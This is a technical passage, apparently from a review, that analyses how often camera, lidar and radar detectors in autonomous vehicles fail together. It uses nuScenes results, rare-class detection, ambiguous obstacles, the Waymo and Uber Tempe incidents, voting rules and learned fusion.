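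Every single-sensor detector scores below 11% on the rare classes. Newer designs haven't reliably helped. FSHNet beats CenterPoint on common classes but not on rare ones. Adding a second sensor isn't enough either, since CCF learns from camera and lidar data together and reaches only 9.2%, probably because it has the same few examples to learn from. The last two rows use image detectors already trained on many other images.

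These scores suggest a common cause, but none of these studies counts how often the sensors miss the same object in rare classes. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* describes its data on rare classes as too sparse to support rules about them.

### Missed or misnamed

When a detector labels a child as an adult, it has found the child, but the error counts in average precision (AP) as both a missed child and a false detection of an adult. Misclassification lowers the scores of rare classes most. Suppose there are 100 ordinary adults for every police officer, and a detector labels every officer correctly but also labels 1% of the ordinary adults as officers. Half of its police officer detections are then wrong, so its precision for that class is 50%.

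Peri and colleagues therefore added a more lenient score. For example, if a detector labels another kind of pedestrian a "construction worker", the score ignores the error instead of counting it as a false detection. In later tests by Ma and colleagues, the AP of the camera-lidar network CMT rose under this score from 34% to 51% for construction workers and from 65% to 73% for trucks. Both groups conclude that detectors often find rare objects but confuse them with related classes.

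The lenient score no longer penalises reporting an adult as a child, but a child reported as an adult still counts as a missed child. CenterPoint's AP for children is 0.1% under both scores, which could mean that it misses children entirely or that it classifies them as adults.

Another test by Ma and colleagues gives better evidence. Their system runs CenterPoint and an image detector separately, then uses the image detector's boxes to relabel CenterPoint's boxes or lower their confidence. It never adds new boxes. When they replaced the image detector with the annotators' own image boxes, AP for rare classes reached 73.6%, compared with 4.3% for CenterPoint alone. CenterPoint must therefore have placed boxes on roughly three-quarters of the rare objects or more, but with the wrong class or too little confidence to distinguish them from false detections.

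CenterPoint can output an almost unlimited number of bounding boxes, many with low confidence, so a car couldn't necessarily use them all. It found 95.5% of pedestrians when any pedestrian class counted as correct. A different lidar detector found only 49% under the stricter confidence and matching rules of the joint-miss count on nuScenes.

Detectors most often misclassify rare vehicles as cars and rare kinds of pedestrian as adults. Results for strollers are harder to interpret, because this analysis matches detections to objects up to 2 m away. If a detector reports only the adult pushing a stroller, the analysis can count the stroller as misclassified even though the detector missed it. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that detecting the adult may be enough for safe driving, but a stroller can also be unattended.

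In one scene, the lidar detector labeled a police officer as an adult, and the image detector labeled the same person as a construction worker. If a detection must have the right class to count, this is a joint miss, even though both detectors found a person. Either label is enough reason for the car to brake, but not to obey the officer's hand signals.

### Rarity or size

Objects in rare classes are often small, so their low scores could be due to either rarity or size. The joint-miss count on nuScenes includes results for five classes. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

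| Class | Both detect | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Camera recall on lidar misses | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% | 19% | 0.49 |
| Truck | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% | 10% | 0.51 |
| Pedestrian | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 27% | 0.31 |
| Traffic cone | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Bicycle | 21.3% | 14.2% | 18.5% | 46.0% | 24% | 0.31 |

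The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8% of traffic cones and 2.9% of trucks. Rarity can't be the main reason for the difference, because both classes have more than 50,000 labels. The camera detector's overall detection rate doesn't explain it either, since it found 47% of cones and 49% of trucks.

The lidar detector missed 56% of cones and 29% of trucks, which accounts for a factor of 1.9 in the difference. The camera detector found 30% of the missed cones but only 10% of the missed trucks, which accounts for another factor of three. A cone can return too few laser points even when it is close and clearly visible in the image. Among cones within 10 m that had fewer than five lidar points, the camera detector alone found about two-thirds. Trucks are large, so one that lidar misses is probably hidden or very far away, which makes it hard for a camera to detect too.

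The two detectors are therefore less likely to both miss a large object, but their errors on large objects are more strongly correlated. The overlap rule exaggerates the effect of size on misses, because it allows much less position error for a cone than for a truck.

Comparing classes of similar size shows the effect of rarity. The table shows AP from the tests by Ma and colleagues. BEVFormer is a camera detector, and the last column is their combination of CenterPoint with the image detector Co-DINO.

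| Class | Frequency | Lidar (CenterPoint) | Camera (BEVFormer) | CenterPoint with Co-DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Common | 86.3% | 50.3% | 89.2% |
| Construction worker | Medium | 22.2% | 21.5% | 63.9% |
| Police officer | Rare | 1.8% | 0.9% | 16.1% |
| Truck | Common | 62.7% | 37.1% | 68.1% |
| Emergency vehicle | Rare | 10.3% | 0.2% | 28.0% |

Police officers are about as large as other adults, yet the camera and lidar detectors both score close to zero on them. Lidar is unlikely to distinguish a uniform, but a camera records it, so the camera detector's low score suggests a lack of training examples. Part of the drop comes from the scoring method, because adults mistaken for officers quickly outnumber the real officers.

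CenterPoint reached 30.2% on the rare classes in Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, compared with 3.5% on nuScenes. Ma and colleagues think it did better because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each rare class. The two datasets also have different classes, and the Argoverse 2 test covered only objects within 50 m.

An object's size seems to matter more than its rarity for whether lidar detects it at all, while rarity seems to matter more for whether the networks classify it correctly. Strollers and pieces of debris are both small and rare, so they are prone to both failures.

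### Image detectors that learned elsewhere

Camera images often contain enough detail to recognise a rare object, even when a camera detector trained for driving fails to recognise it. Ma and colleagues compared how well detectors draw boxes around objects in nuScenes images and name them. On rare classes, DenseBEV, which estimates three-dimensional boxes, scored 3.7%, while Co-DINO, which draws boxes only in the image, scored 34.5%. DenseBEV's boxes also fit less well in the image, but that can't explain the whole gap, because on common classes DenseBEV scored more than half as high as Co-DINO (41.2% against 72.2%).

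A probable reason is that Co-DINO was trained on more data. Drawing a two-dimensional box on a photograph is much cheaper than placing a three-dimensional one, so image detectors can be trained on large general collections before any driving data. Ma and colleagues started from publicly released image detectors and trained them further on nuScenes. Combining CenterPoint with Co-DINO raised mAP on rare classes from 4.3% to 16.9%. Training Co-DINO on additional driving images raised it to 23.5%, and better ways of combining the confidence scores raised it to 29.2%.

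*FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses OWLv2, an image detector that learned from more than 10 billion pairs of images and text. A user types a phrase such as "construction worker", and OWLv2 draws boxes around whatever matches it. A second network estimates the distance for every pixel. FOMO-3D uses these distances to place each box in space, corrects its position with lidar data along the same line of sight, and adds it to the boxes from the lidar detector.

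Image–text training isn't essential for detecting rare classes. In the system built by Ma and colleagues, GroundingDINO, which adds this training to an earlier detector called DINO, reached 26.0% on rare classes, compared with 23.3% for DINO. Co-DINO did better than both without image–text training.

Yang and colleagues dispute the assumption that lidar detectors find nearly everything, noting that small or distant objects return few points. Their system, FOMO-3D, can add an object that only the camera found, while the system by Ma and colleagues discards camera boxes with no matching lidar box. In two of the latter system's failures, it discarded heavily hidden cars that the image detector had found and the lidar detector had missed. Ma and colleagues' system still scored slightly higher than FOMO-3D on rare classes, so correcting lidar detections may matter at least as much on nuScenes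 as adding ones that only the camera found.

Distance removes much of the benefit. Within 30 m, CenterPoint with Co-DINO had an AP of 37.0% for children and 18.7% for police officers. Beyond 30 m, these fell to 1.5% and zero. Strollers were an exception, with 42.0% within 30 m and 40.5% beyond it, though there were few to test on.

Extra images can also help reduce false detections, but so can even a weak camera detector trained on the same drives. In 2022, Peri and colleagues deleted every lidar detection that had no matching detection nearby from the camera detector FCOS3D. AP for strollers rose from 8.7% to 31.6%, although the filter could only remove detections. Ignoring false strollers that overlapped other labelled objects had raised AP only to 9.8%, so most of the false strollers the filter deleted were probably in places with no labelled object.

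### Obstacles without a name

A car can avoid an object in its lane without identifying it. A class-independent obstacle detector reports only that something occupies part of the road. The simplest kind estimates the road surface from lidar points and reports any cluster of points above it. It uses no labelled examples, so a horse is no harder to detect than a car of the same size.

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025), a survey, also describes learned versions. Some networks divide the surroundings into small cells and predict what occupies each one, for any class a user describes in words and without three-dimensional labels. Some lidar detectors borrow the text part of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. If a developer uses the same pretrained model in both the camera and the lidar channel, its blind spots become a new common cause of failure.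 Ma and colleagues warn that such models inherit the biases of the internet data they learned from, which also contains few examples of rare things.

We have little evidence of how well these methods work for objects outside the 18 labelled classes. CenterPoint found 89.3% of labelled objects when misclassifications were ignored, but all of those objects belonged to the 18 classes. Debris comes closest to an open-ended class because it can have almost any shape, and it was the hardest class for CenterPoint with Co-DINO, at 11.4%. More examples of debris may not help much if new debris looks different from all of them.

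An obstacle detector also lacks the learned information that helps a trained network reject false detections. Spray forms a cluster of lidar points above the road, as a horse does. If the software brakes for every such cluster, the car will stop for spray, but if it brakes only for recognised classes, the detector no longer helps with unfamiliar objects.

The case for an obstacle detector is strong for an overturned truck. The truck is large and returns many laser points, so if the camera and lidar networks both fail to recognise it, the cause is their training. Radar should also receive a strong echo from most angles, but its software may filter out a motionless object as part of the roadside. The case is weaker for a small piece of debris 60 m ahead, because few or no laser points may land on it. An image detector with broader training might still recognise the debris, but estimating its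 distance would be difficult without lidar.

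## Ambiguous shapes and scenes

Even when a working sensor has a clear view of debris, its data may also fit something harmless. Suppose a dark brick 15 cm tall lies 50 m ahead of a windscreen camera mounted 1.4 m above the road. The line of sight over the top of the brick meets the road at 56 m, so the brick covers the same part of the image as a flat strip of tar running from 50 m to 56 m. A network can learn from training which of the two is more likely, but it can't distinguish them by outline alone.

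This ambiguity differs from occlusion because light from the brick reaches the camera. It also differs from the problem of unfamiliar classes, since the network may have learned from thousands of bricks. An ambiguity causes all the sensors to miss an object only if a harmless interpretation fits the data from every sensor. The table lists the likely interpretations for four cases, inferred from how each sensor measures.

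| Object | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain across a driveway | Crack, cable or shadow | Open gap with a few stray points | Drain cover or overhead cable |
| Low debris | Stain on the road | Bare road | Road clutter |
| Stopped car under a bridge | Usually clear | Usually clear | Part of the bridge |
| Picture of a person on a bus | Real person | Flat panel, which is correct | Side of a bus, which is correct |

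Chains and debris can mislead all three sensors. A bridge mainly confuses radar, and a picture mainly confuses the camera.

### Chains and gate arms

At 20 m, a chain 2 cm thick is about one pixel tall in the nuScenes front camera, and the beams of the nuScenes lidar are 45 cm apart. If each beam is 6 cm wide at that distance, a level chain hangs entirely between two beams about four times in five. A chain that sags by 30 cm crosses a beam about five times in six, but only along short stretches.

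When a lidar beam does hit the chain, less than half of its light lands on the metal. The rest continues to whatever is behind, which may return the stronger signal. The upright posts at either end cross several beams, so the lidar data can look like an open gateway. A gate arm 10 cm tall is easier for the camera to detect because it spans about six pixels, but a level arm still falls between two lidar beams nearly two-thirds of the time. Denser lidars reduce this problem. Beams a quarter of a degree apart would hit almost any chain at 20 m, although each return would still be partial.

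The curved links of a steel chain should scatter some radar waves back to the sensor. But a radar that doesn't measure elevation can't tell a chain at bumper height from a drain cover or an overhead cable, since none of them moves. A wooden or plastic barrier arm returns a weaker echo.

### Low debris

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025). *Lost and Found* (2016), an early benchmark for detecting such debris, explains that cameras struggle with it because the objects cover very little of the image and can have any shape or appearance.

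A stereo camera can in principle distinguish the brick from the tar, because the brick's top is closer to the camera than the road behind it. But with lenses 30 cm apart and the nuScenes focal length, that difference in distance shifts the image by less than one pixel at 50 m. A lidar measures the difference directly, but only if a beam hits the brick.

Singh, Kamireddypalli and colleagues (2020), in *LiDAR guided Small obstacle Segmentation*, tested how much a sparse lidar adds to a single camera. They placed stones, bricks and other objects smaller than a car wheel on roads and labelled them in 2,927 images. Their software searched each ring of lidar points for a sudden change in distance, marked the matching area of the image as a possible obstacle, and gave both the image and this map to a network. A third version also carried obstacles forward from earlier frames by finding the same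 patch in the new image. The results are for the network DeepLab-V3+:

| Input | Obstacles found | False detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 39% | 28% |
| Image and current lidar map | 50% | 26% |
| The same, plus earlier lidar detections | 60% | 18% |

The geometry of a 16-beam lidar helps explain why earlier frames matter. The beams are 2° apart. If the lidar is level and 1.8 m above a flat road, one beam hits a 15 cm brick when the brick is 34 to 31 m away, and no other beam hits it until it is 21 m away. At 50 km/h, the car covers those first 3 m in a fifth of a second, during which a typical lidar turns twice. Software that discards the data from those two turns has no lidar evidence of the brick for the next 10 m.

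The lidar supplied information that the camera network lacked. Adding the current lidar map raised the share of obstacles the network found by a net 11 percentage points, equal to 18% of those it had missed with the image alone. These figures don't measure how many obstacles both sensors missed, because Singh and colleagues didn't score a separate lidar detector on the same obstacles. The test set has only 460 images from two drives, so many of them probably show the same few objects.

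The comparison may make cameras look worse than they usually are. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for unexpected objects in camera images, tested camera-only methods on the same dataset, and they missed most of the obstacles. It notes that the images are deliberately difficult, with blur, poor light and barely visible objects. Some of the camera's misses therefore come from poor light, which affects lidar much less.

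A denser lidar doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded debris with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras in 70 sequences, 68 of them staged with objects such as a computer monitor. A typical object was less than a metre tall and had fewer than 50 lidar points on average. They adapted several methods for finding unexpected objects to lidar data. Although the lidar had recorded the debris, the networks tended to assign it to a familiar class with high confidence, so the confidence scores gave little sign of a possible error. This is probably due in part to the choice of objects, which were absent from the training data.

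Class-independent obstacle detectors have a related problem, because they have to separate debris from the road surface. Nekrasov and colleagues warn that methods for removing the road surface are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. Raising the threshold stops the detector from reporting bumps as obstacles, but also makes it miss small objects such as bricks.

Nekrasov and colleagues labelled debris up to 150 m away but scored only objects within 50 m that had at least five lidar points, which leaves out the hardest cases. As on nuScenes, this can exclude both objects that only the camera detects and objects that camera and lidar both miss. The recordings include synchronised images, so researchers could run a camera detector on them and count both kinds. None of these debris datasets includes radar.

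### A stopped car under a bridge

A stopped car 100 m ahead of a radar mounted 50 cm above the road is almost level with the radar. The underside of a bridge 5 m above the same spot is only 2.6° higher. A radar that can't measure elevation receives two strong echoes from the same direction and can't determine which one comes from road level.

Radial speed doesn't help distinguish the car from the bridge, because both are stationary. If the approaching vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h, the bridge's greater height makes its radial speed differ from the car's by just 0.03 m/s. The radar used for the *CARRADA Dataset* can only distinguish speeds that differ by at least 0.42 m/s.

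If the software brakes for every strong stationary radar echo, it will brake for bridges and overhead signs, but if it ignores these echoes, it will miss some stopped cars. A stopped car is easier to identify if the radar tracked it while it was moving, because its earlier movement shows that it isn't part of a bridge.

4D radar also measures elevation angle, but it needs a tall enough antenna array to separate objects at different heights. Its angular resolution in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the height of the array, so a radar with a 4 mm wavelength needs an array about 9 cm tall to separate two objects 2.6° apart. A shorter array can still estimate the height of a single echo fairly well, but when the car and the bridge fall into the same range cell, it may report one object at a height between them.

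The K-Radar scores give only weak evidence on how well this works. Radar detectors did well in the fog scenes, some of which show roadside parking spaces, so they can probably detect many parked cars. But there are no separate scores for parked cars or for cars under bridges. A useful test would score the same detector on such cars with and without the elevation data.

Camera and lidar should rarely share this error. A lidar measures the height of each point, so it places the bridge well above the car. At 100 m, however, a 32-beam lidar may put only one row of points on the car, or none. A camera shows the car and the bridge in different parts of the image. Deep shadow under the bridge can still hide the car from the camera, but the cause is then poor lighting rather than an ambiguous scene.

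### A person printed on a bus

A photograph of a person on the side of a bus has the outline, clothing and face that a camera network uses to recognise people. A picture 1 m tall on a bus 20 m away has the same height in the image as a 1.7 m adult at 34 m, so the network could also misjudge the distance and report a pedestrian beyond the side of the bus.

Lidar points on the picture lie on one flat surface, apart from measurement errors of about 2 cm. A real person standing in front of the bus would be at least 20 cm closer. Radar receives an echo from the bus but none from the picture. The missing echo is weaker evidence than the flat lidar points, because a bus can also hide a real person from radar.

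A picture of a person on a flat surface can cause a false detection by the camera. Lidar and radar shouldn't make the same error, so a check against lidar could remove it. But a filter that rejects every person close to a flat surface could also reject someone leaning against a van, especially at long range, where only a few lidar points land on them. The debris datasets don't test detection on pictures, so they can't be used to estimate how often either error occurs.

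Some scenes remain ambiguous even when every sensor measures correctly. In its 2024 investigation of Waymo, the US road safety regulator asked how the company's software handles objects that are normally stationary but appear to move, such as those on a trailer. All three sensors detect a traffic sign on a trailer as a solid object, but the software has to determine that the car should avoid the sign without obeying it.

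### Shapes designed to be missed

An object's shape determines both its outline in the image and the positions of its lidar points, so shape can cause detection to fail in both camera and lidar even though they use different light. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* with specially designed objects that systems combining the two sensors failed to detect. The effect also occurred with a 3D-printed object recorded by real sensors, and it carried over between different ways of combining the data.

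Cao and colleagues searched for shapes that would cause failures, so their results show that a visible object can defeat both sensors, but not how often an ordinary box or piece of scrap metal has such a shape. The results still weaken the argument that two sensors are safe because nothing is likely to mislead both at once.

### Waymo's collisions with chains and gates

In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into 22 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars, which carry cameras, lidar and radar. Some of the cars had hit gates or chains. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) describes several of the incidents as collisions with "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver should avoid. That description covers the whole investigation, which also included collisions with parked vehicles, so the chains may not all have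 been easy to see.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and nine more with similar barriers between February and December 2024. Nobody was injured. The recall covered software on 1,212 vehicles, and Waymo replaced it between 7 November and 26 December 2024. Waymo says the new version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but the report gives no collision rates from before or after the change.

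Camera, lidar and radar may all have missed the object in these collisions, but the report doesn't establish that. It attributes the collisions to how the object "was detected" or how the system "responded to the detection", but names no sensor and marks the cause as not reported. The cars may have missed a chain completely, detected it too late, mistaken it for something harmless, or recognised it and planned badly. A law firm's summary, Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), is no more specific, describing the problem as "detection and avoidance".

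Because Waymo fixed the problem with software, its sensors probably recorded enough information to avoid at least some of these collisions. The fix could have changed the maps or the driving rules instead of the detectors. NHTSA had asked Waymo how its cars deal with gated properties and barriers moved after the company has mapped an area.

Waymo's report on an earlier recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, is more specific. It explains that a car could hit a pole if, among other conditions, the map showed no hard road edge in front of it and the perception system gave the pole a "low damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. The system had detected the pole but misjudged it. It isn't clear from the report on chains and gates whether the same thing happened there.

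### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a roof lidar, eight radars and a set of cameras. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what the system recorded:

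| Time before impact | Sensor | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Lidar | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Lidar | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Lidar | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 s | Lidar | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
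| 1.5 s | Lidar | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar and lidar both detected the woman about 100 m away, and the system reported no sensor failure. Neither sensor missed her if any detection at the right place counts, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian in the entire 5.6 seconds, which is a miss if the class must be correct. NTSB attributes the failure to classify her correctly to a design that didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The changing classes also fit an ambiguous shape, because a person side-on with a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a bicycle.

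Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that the pedestrian was walking across the road. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary and expected a newly classified vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane. When the system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision required harder braking than its design allowed. It then held back any braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid unnecessary emergency manoeuvres.

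The NTSB gives the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and lists Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking system, partly because its radars and Uber's used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, and the original system avoided the collision in 17 of them. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it can't show whether Volvo's camera would have recognised her in the dark.

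It is also unclear what Uber's camera channel detected. The timeline lists only radar and lidar, but the system combined all three sensors and gave some priority over others, so the camera's absence doesn't prove that it missed the pedestrian. In the recorded video, she becomes visible about 2 seconds before impact, more than 3 seconds after the first radar and lidar detections. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably better than the fleet-monitoring camera's recording suggests.

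Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. If that is right, the sensors had recorded enough to identify her in time. But Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied, and tested several changes at once. The report also doesn't identify which sensor's data made the difference.

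## Voting, learned fusion and shared calibration

In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the woman, but the software that processed their data kept discarding her earlier positions. Good detections are of little use if the car combines them badly. Combining them well can also correct one channel's errors if the other channels don't make the same ones.

The simplest way to combine separate channels is a vote. The car can accept an object if any channel detects it, if all of them do, or if at least two out of three do.

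### Three voting rules

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar channel each miss 10% of objects and each report a ghost 1% of the time when the road is empty. Suppose also that their errors are independent. The "any" rule, which accepts an object if at least one channel reports it, misses an object only when all three channels do, which happens 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. But it also accepts a ghost from any one channel, so its ghost rate is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The "all" rule, which requires all three channels to report the object, accepts almost no ghosts but misses an object whenever at least one channel does, which happens 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the time.

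Now suppose the errors are partly dependent. One object in 50 is hidden from all three channels, perhaps behind a van, and one empty moment in 500 produces the same ghost in all three, perhaps from a reflection in a steel tanker. Each channel still has a 10% miss rate and a 1% ghost rate, and the remaining errors are independent. The table shows misses per 10,000 checks with an object present and ghosts per 10,000 checks of empty road.

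| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, shared causes | Ghosts, independent | Ghosts, shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Any of three | 10 | 205 | 297 | 258 |
| Two of three | 280 | 385 | 3 | 22 |
| All three | 2,710 | 2,409 | 0.01 | 20 |

The "any" rule protects best against misses, but it depends most on the channels' errors being independent. Correlated errors raise its misses twentyfold, even though the correlation between any two channels is only 0.18, less than half the 0.40 between the camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes. Misses rise by about 40% under the two-of-three rule. They fall under the "all" rule, because fewer objects are affected when misses coincide.

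On an empty road, the "any" rule would produce a ghost every 34 seconds. The two-of-three rule would produce one every 56 minutes with independent errors and every 8 minutes with the shared cause. The rates behind these figures are invented, and tracking software would filter out many brief ghosts, but the intervals illustrate why a developer can't make a car brake for everything that any sensor reports.

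The nuScenes count shows the same pattern in misses for two real detectors. The lidar detector alone missed 39.8% of objects. Accepting a report from either detector would reduce this to 31.2%, while requiring reports from both would raise it to 62.2%.

Before a vote, the car must also decide which reports describe the same object. If the camera places a pedestrian at 43 m and the lidar places the same person at 40 m, a car with a matching limit of 2 m treats the reports as two objects. Under the "any" rule, the car then registers a ghost as well as the real pedestrian. Under the "all" rule, neither report has a match, so the car misses a person whom both channels detected. A looser limit fixes this but can also match unrelated ghosts, which the car then accepts as a confirmed object.

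### Mobileye's argument

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, based a safety argument on the two-of-three rule. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua set a target of about one dangerous error per billion hours of driving. They count two kinds of sensing error separately. In a safety-critical miss, the sensing system makes a dangerous situation appear safe, and in a safety-critical ghost, it makes a safe situation appear dangerous.

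The argument doesn't need complete independence. It requires only that, for each kind of error and each pair of channels:

probability that both err ≤ c × p²

Let p be each channel's error rate and c an upper limit on the joint-miss ratio (or the same ratio for ghosts). Three channels form three pairs, so the vote errs with probability at most 3cp². If each channel errs in one hour out of 100,000, the system meets the target if c is at most 3.3.

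The joint-miss ratio of 1.46 on nuScenes is weak evidence that a ratio of 3.3 is generous, because the camera detector there missed so many objects that the ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.87. For channels that err once in 100,000 hours, a ratio of 3.3 corresponds to an error correlation (ρ) of about 0.00002. If ρ were 0.01, the ratio would be about 1,000, and the limit on the vote's error rate would rise to three in 10 million hours. Showing that ρ is small enough takes about as much driving as testing the whole system.

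The case for a low c is therefore mainly physical. Radar works in bad weather but can register harmless metal as an obstacle, while a camera works poorly in bad weather but doesn't have that problem with metal. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors acknowledge that fog, rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ghosts from particles in the air. Since they count misses and ghosts separately, such weather wouldn't cause both channels to make the same kind of error.

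The weather evidence supports only half of this claim. Lidar records snow and spray as solid objects, and a camera probably wouldn't make the same false detections. But fog can make both sensors miss real objects, because the droplets weaken the lidar's laser light and reduce the contrast in the camera image. Snow and ice also covered the K-Radar car's camera and lidar in the same kinds of weather. Counting false detections and misses separately is sensible, but bad weather can still cause both sensors to miss objects.

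When the camera and lidar both miss an object, a two-of-three vote rejects it even if the radar detects it. Suppose that in fog the camera misses 30% of objects, the lidar 20% and the radar 10%, all independently. The vote then misses 9.8%, barely less than the 10% the radar misses alone. The "any" rule, which accepts an object if at least one sensor detects it, would miss 0.6%.

### Two channels that can each drive

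Mobileye later moved to a design it calls True Redundancy, which has the same two channels that Weast proposes: cameras alone, and radar with lidar. He worked for Mobileye's owner at the time, Intel, and presents the arithmetic for such a design. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. His target is one failure in 10 million. (He describes the result as 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but his own figure of one injury crash in 50,000 hours makes it 2,000 times safer.)

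The design meets that target only if ρ is below about 0.0009. At a ρ of 0.01, both channels would fail together about once in a million hours. Weast calculates that a fleet of a million cars with that failure rate would have an accident every hour.

Two channels also can't settle a disagreement by majority. If one reports a pedestrian and the other reports an empty road, the car has to choose between braking and driving on. Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle (the "any" rule), and the ghost rates then roughly add up. Weast accepts the extra ghosts because needless braking is merely uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. But he also observes that people often follow too closely to stop if the car in front brakes as hard as it can.

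He counts only sensing errors that would change what the car should do. An object 50 m from the side of the road doesn't matter, and missing an object in one frame out of 60 may not matter either. This removes many misses, but it doesn't make the rest more independent. On nuScenes, camera and lidar both missed only 5% of the objects within 10 m, but the joint-miss ratio there was 1.78, the highest of any distance band.

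Mobileye's later documents describe a rule called Primary–Guardian–Fallback for outputs that aren't a simple yes or no, such as the position of a lane. The primary system proposes an answer, and the guardian accepts or rejects it. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's answer. The result can be wrong only if at least two of the three systems err, so the rule relies on their errors being independent, as a vote does.

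Mobileye has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells camera-based systems and could test them with far less driving if others accept that failure rates multiply. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the calculation depends on how often the channels err together, and neither the 2017 paper nor Weast measures this.

Putting radar and lidar in the same channel does have an advantage in fog. If fog disables the camera channel and weakens the lidar, the radar-lidar channel still has its radar, and no vote can overrule it. This works only if that channel can still detect objects when its lidar data is poor.

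### Incomplete redundancy

In 2020 work on safety requirements for sensor systems, Anders Cassel and colleagues used "incomplete redundancy" to describe sensors that can replace one another for only part of a task. Camera, lidar and radar can all detect a car ahead, but only the camera can read the colour of a traffic light.

A small gap in coverage can remove most of the benefit of redundancy. If two independent channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, and 1% of driving depends on something only one of them can measure, that 1% alone produces a failure about once in a million hours, a hundred times the rate calculated for complete redundancy.

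Voting can make such a gap worse. A small piece of debris may return no useful radar echo. If the camera misses 10% of such pieces, the lidar 5% and the radar all of them, a two-of-three vote succeeds only when the camera and lidar both detect the debris. The vote then misses 14.5% of the pieces, more than the camera or lidar alone.

The car could avoid this by counting only the channels that should be able to detect the object, but it would need to know each detector's limits. The maps of expected recall from the nuScenes joint-miss study contain this kind of information, but they leave out weather and light, which can change those limits from one minute to the next.

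### How learned fusion removes diversity

In learned fusion, one network combines the sensors before it reports any objects, so there are no separate votes to count. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* distinguishes three methods by the stage at which the data come together:

- Early fusion attaches image information to individual lidar points.
- Deep fusion merges features inside the network, often on a map of the surroundings seen from above.
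- Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and merges their boxes afterwards, as a vote does.

Early fusion is the clearest example of how a network can lose the camera's independence. If a pedestrian returns no lidar points, the network has nothing to attach the image information to, even if the person fills half the image. Other networks depend on lidar later. TransFusion, for example, relies mainly on lidar data to choose where to look for objects, but also uses images to help find those that are hard to detect with lidar.

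The benchmark tested what this means in practice. It ran networks available in 2022 on nuScenes data with simulated faults. The table shows mAP:

| Detector | Sensors | No fault | No lidar points | Objects lose lidar points | Front camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 56.8% | 0% | 28.4% | Unaffected |
| DETR3D | Camera | 34.9% | Unaffected | Unaffected | 3.3% |
| PointAugmenting | Both | 46.9% | 0% | 21.3% | 31.6% |
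| MVX-Net | Both | 61.0% | 0% | 34.0% | 17.5% |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.9% | 0% | 34.6% | 64.4% |

Without lidar points, all three fusion networks detected nothing, although all six camera images were intact. DETR3D, a separate camera detector of the time, could score 34.9% with those images.

MVX-Net also failed when it had only the front camera. Its score fell to 17.5%, even though its lidar data was complete and CenterPoint reached 56.8% from lidar alone. MVX-Net therefore behaved rather like the "all" rule, since losing either sensor was enough to ruin the result. Losing five cameras barely affected TransFusion, but only because it used them so little.

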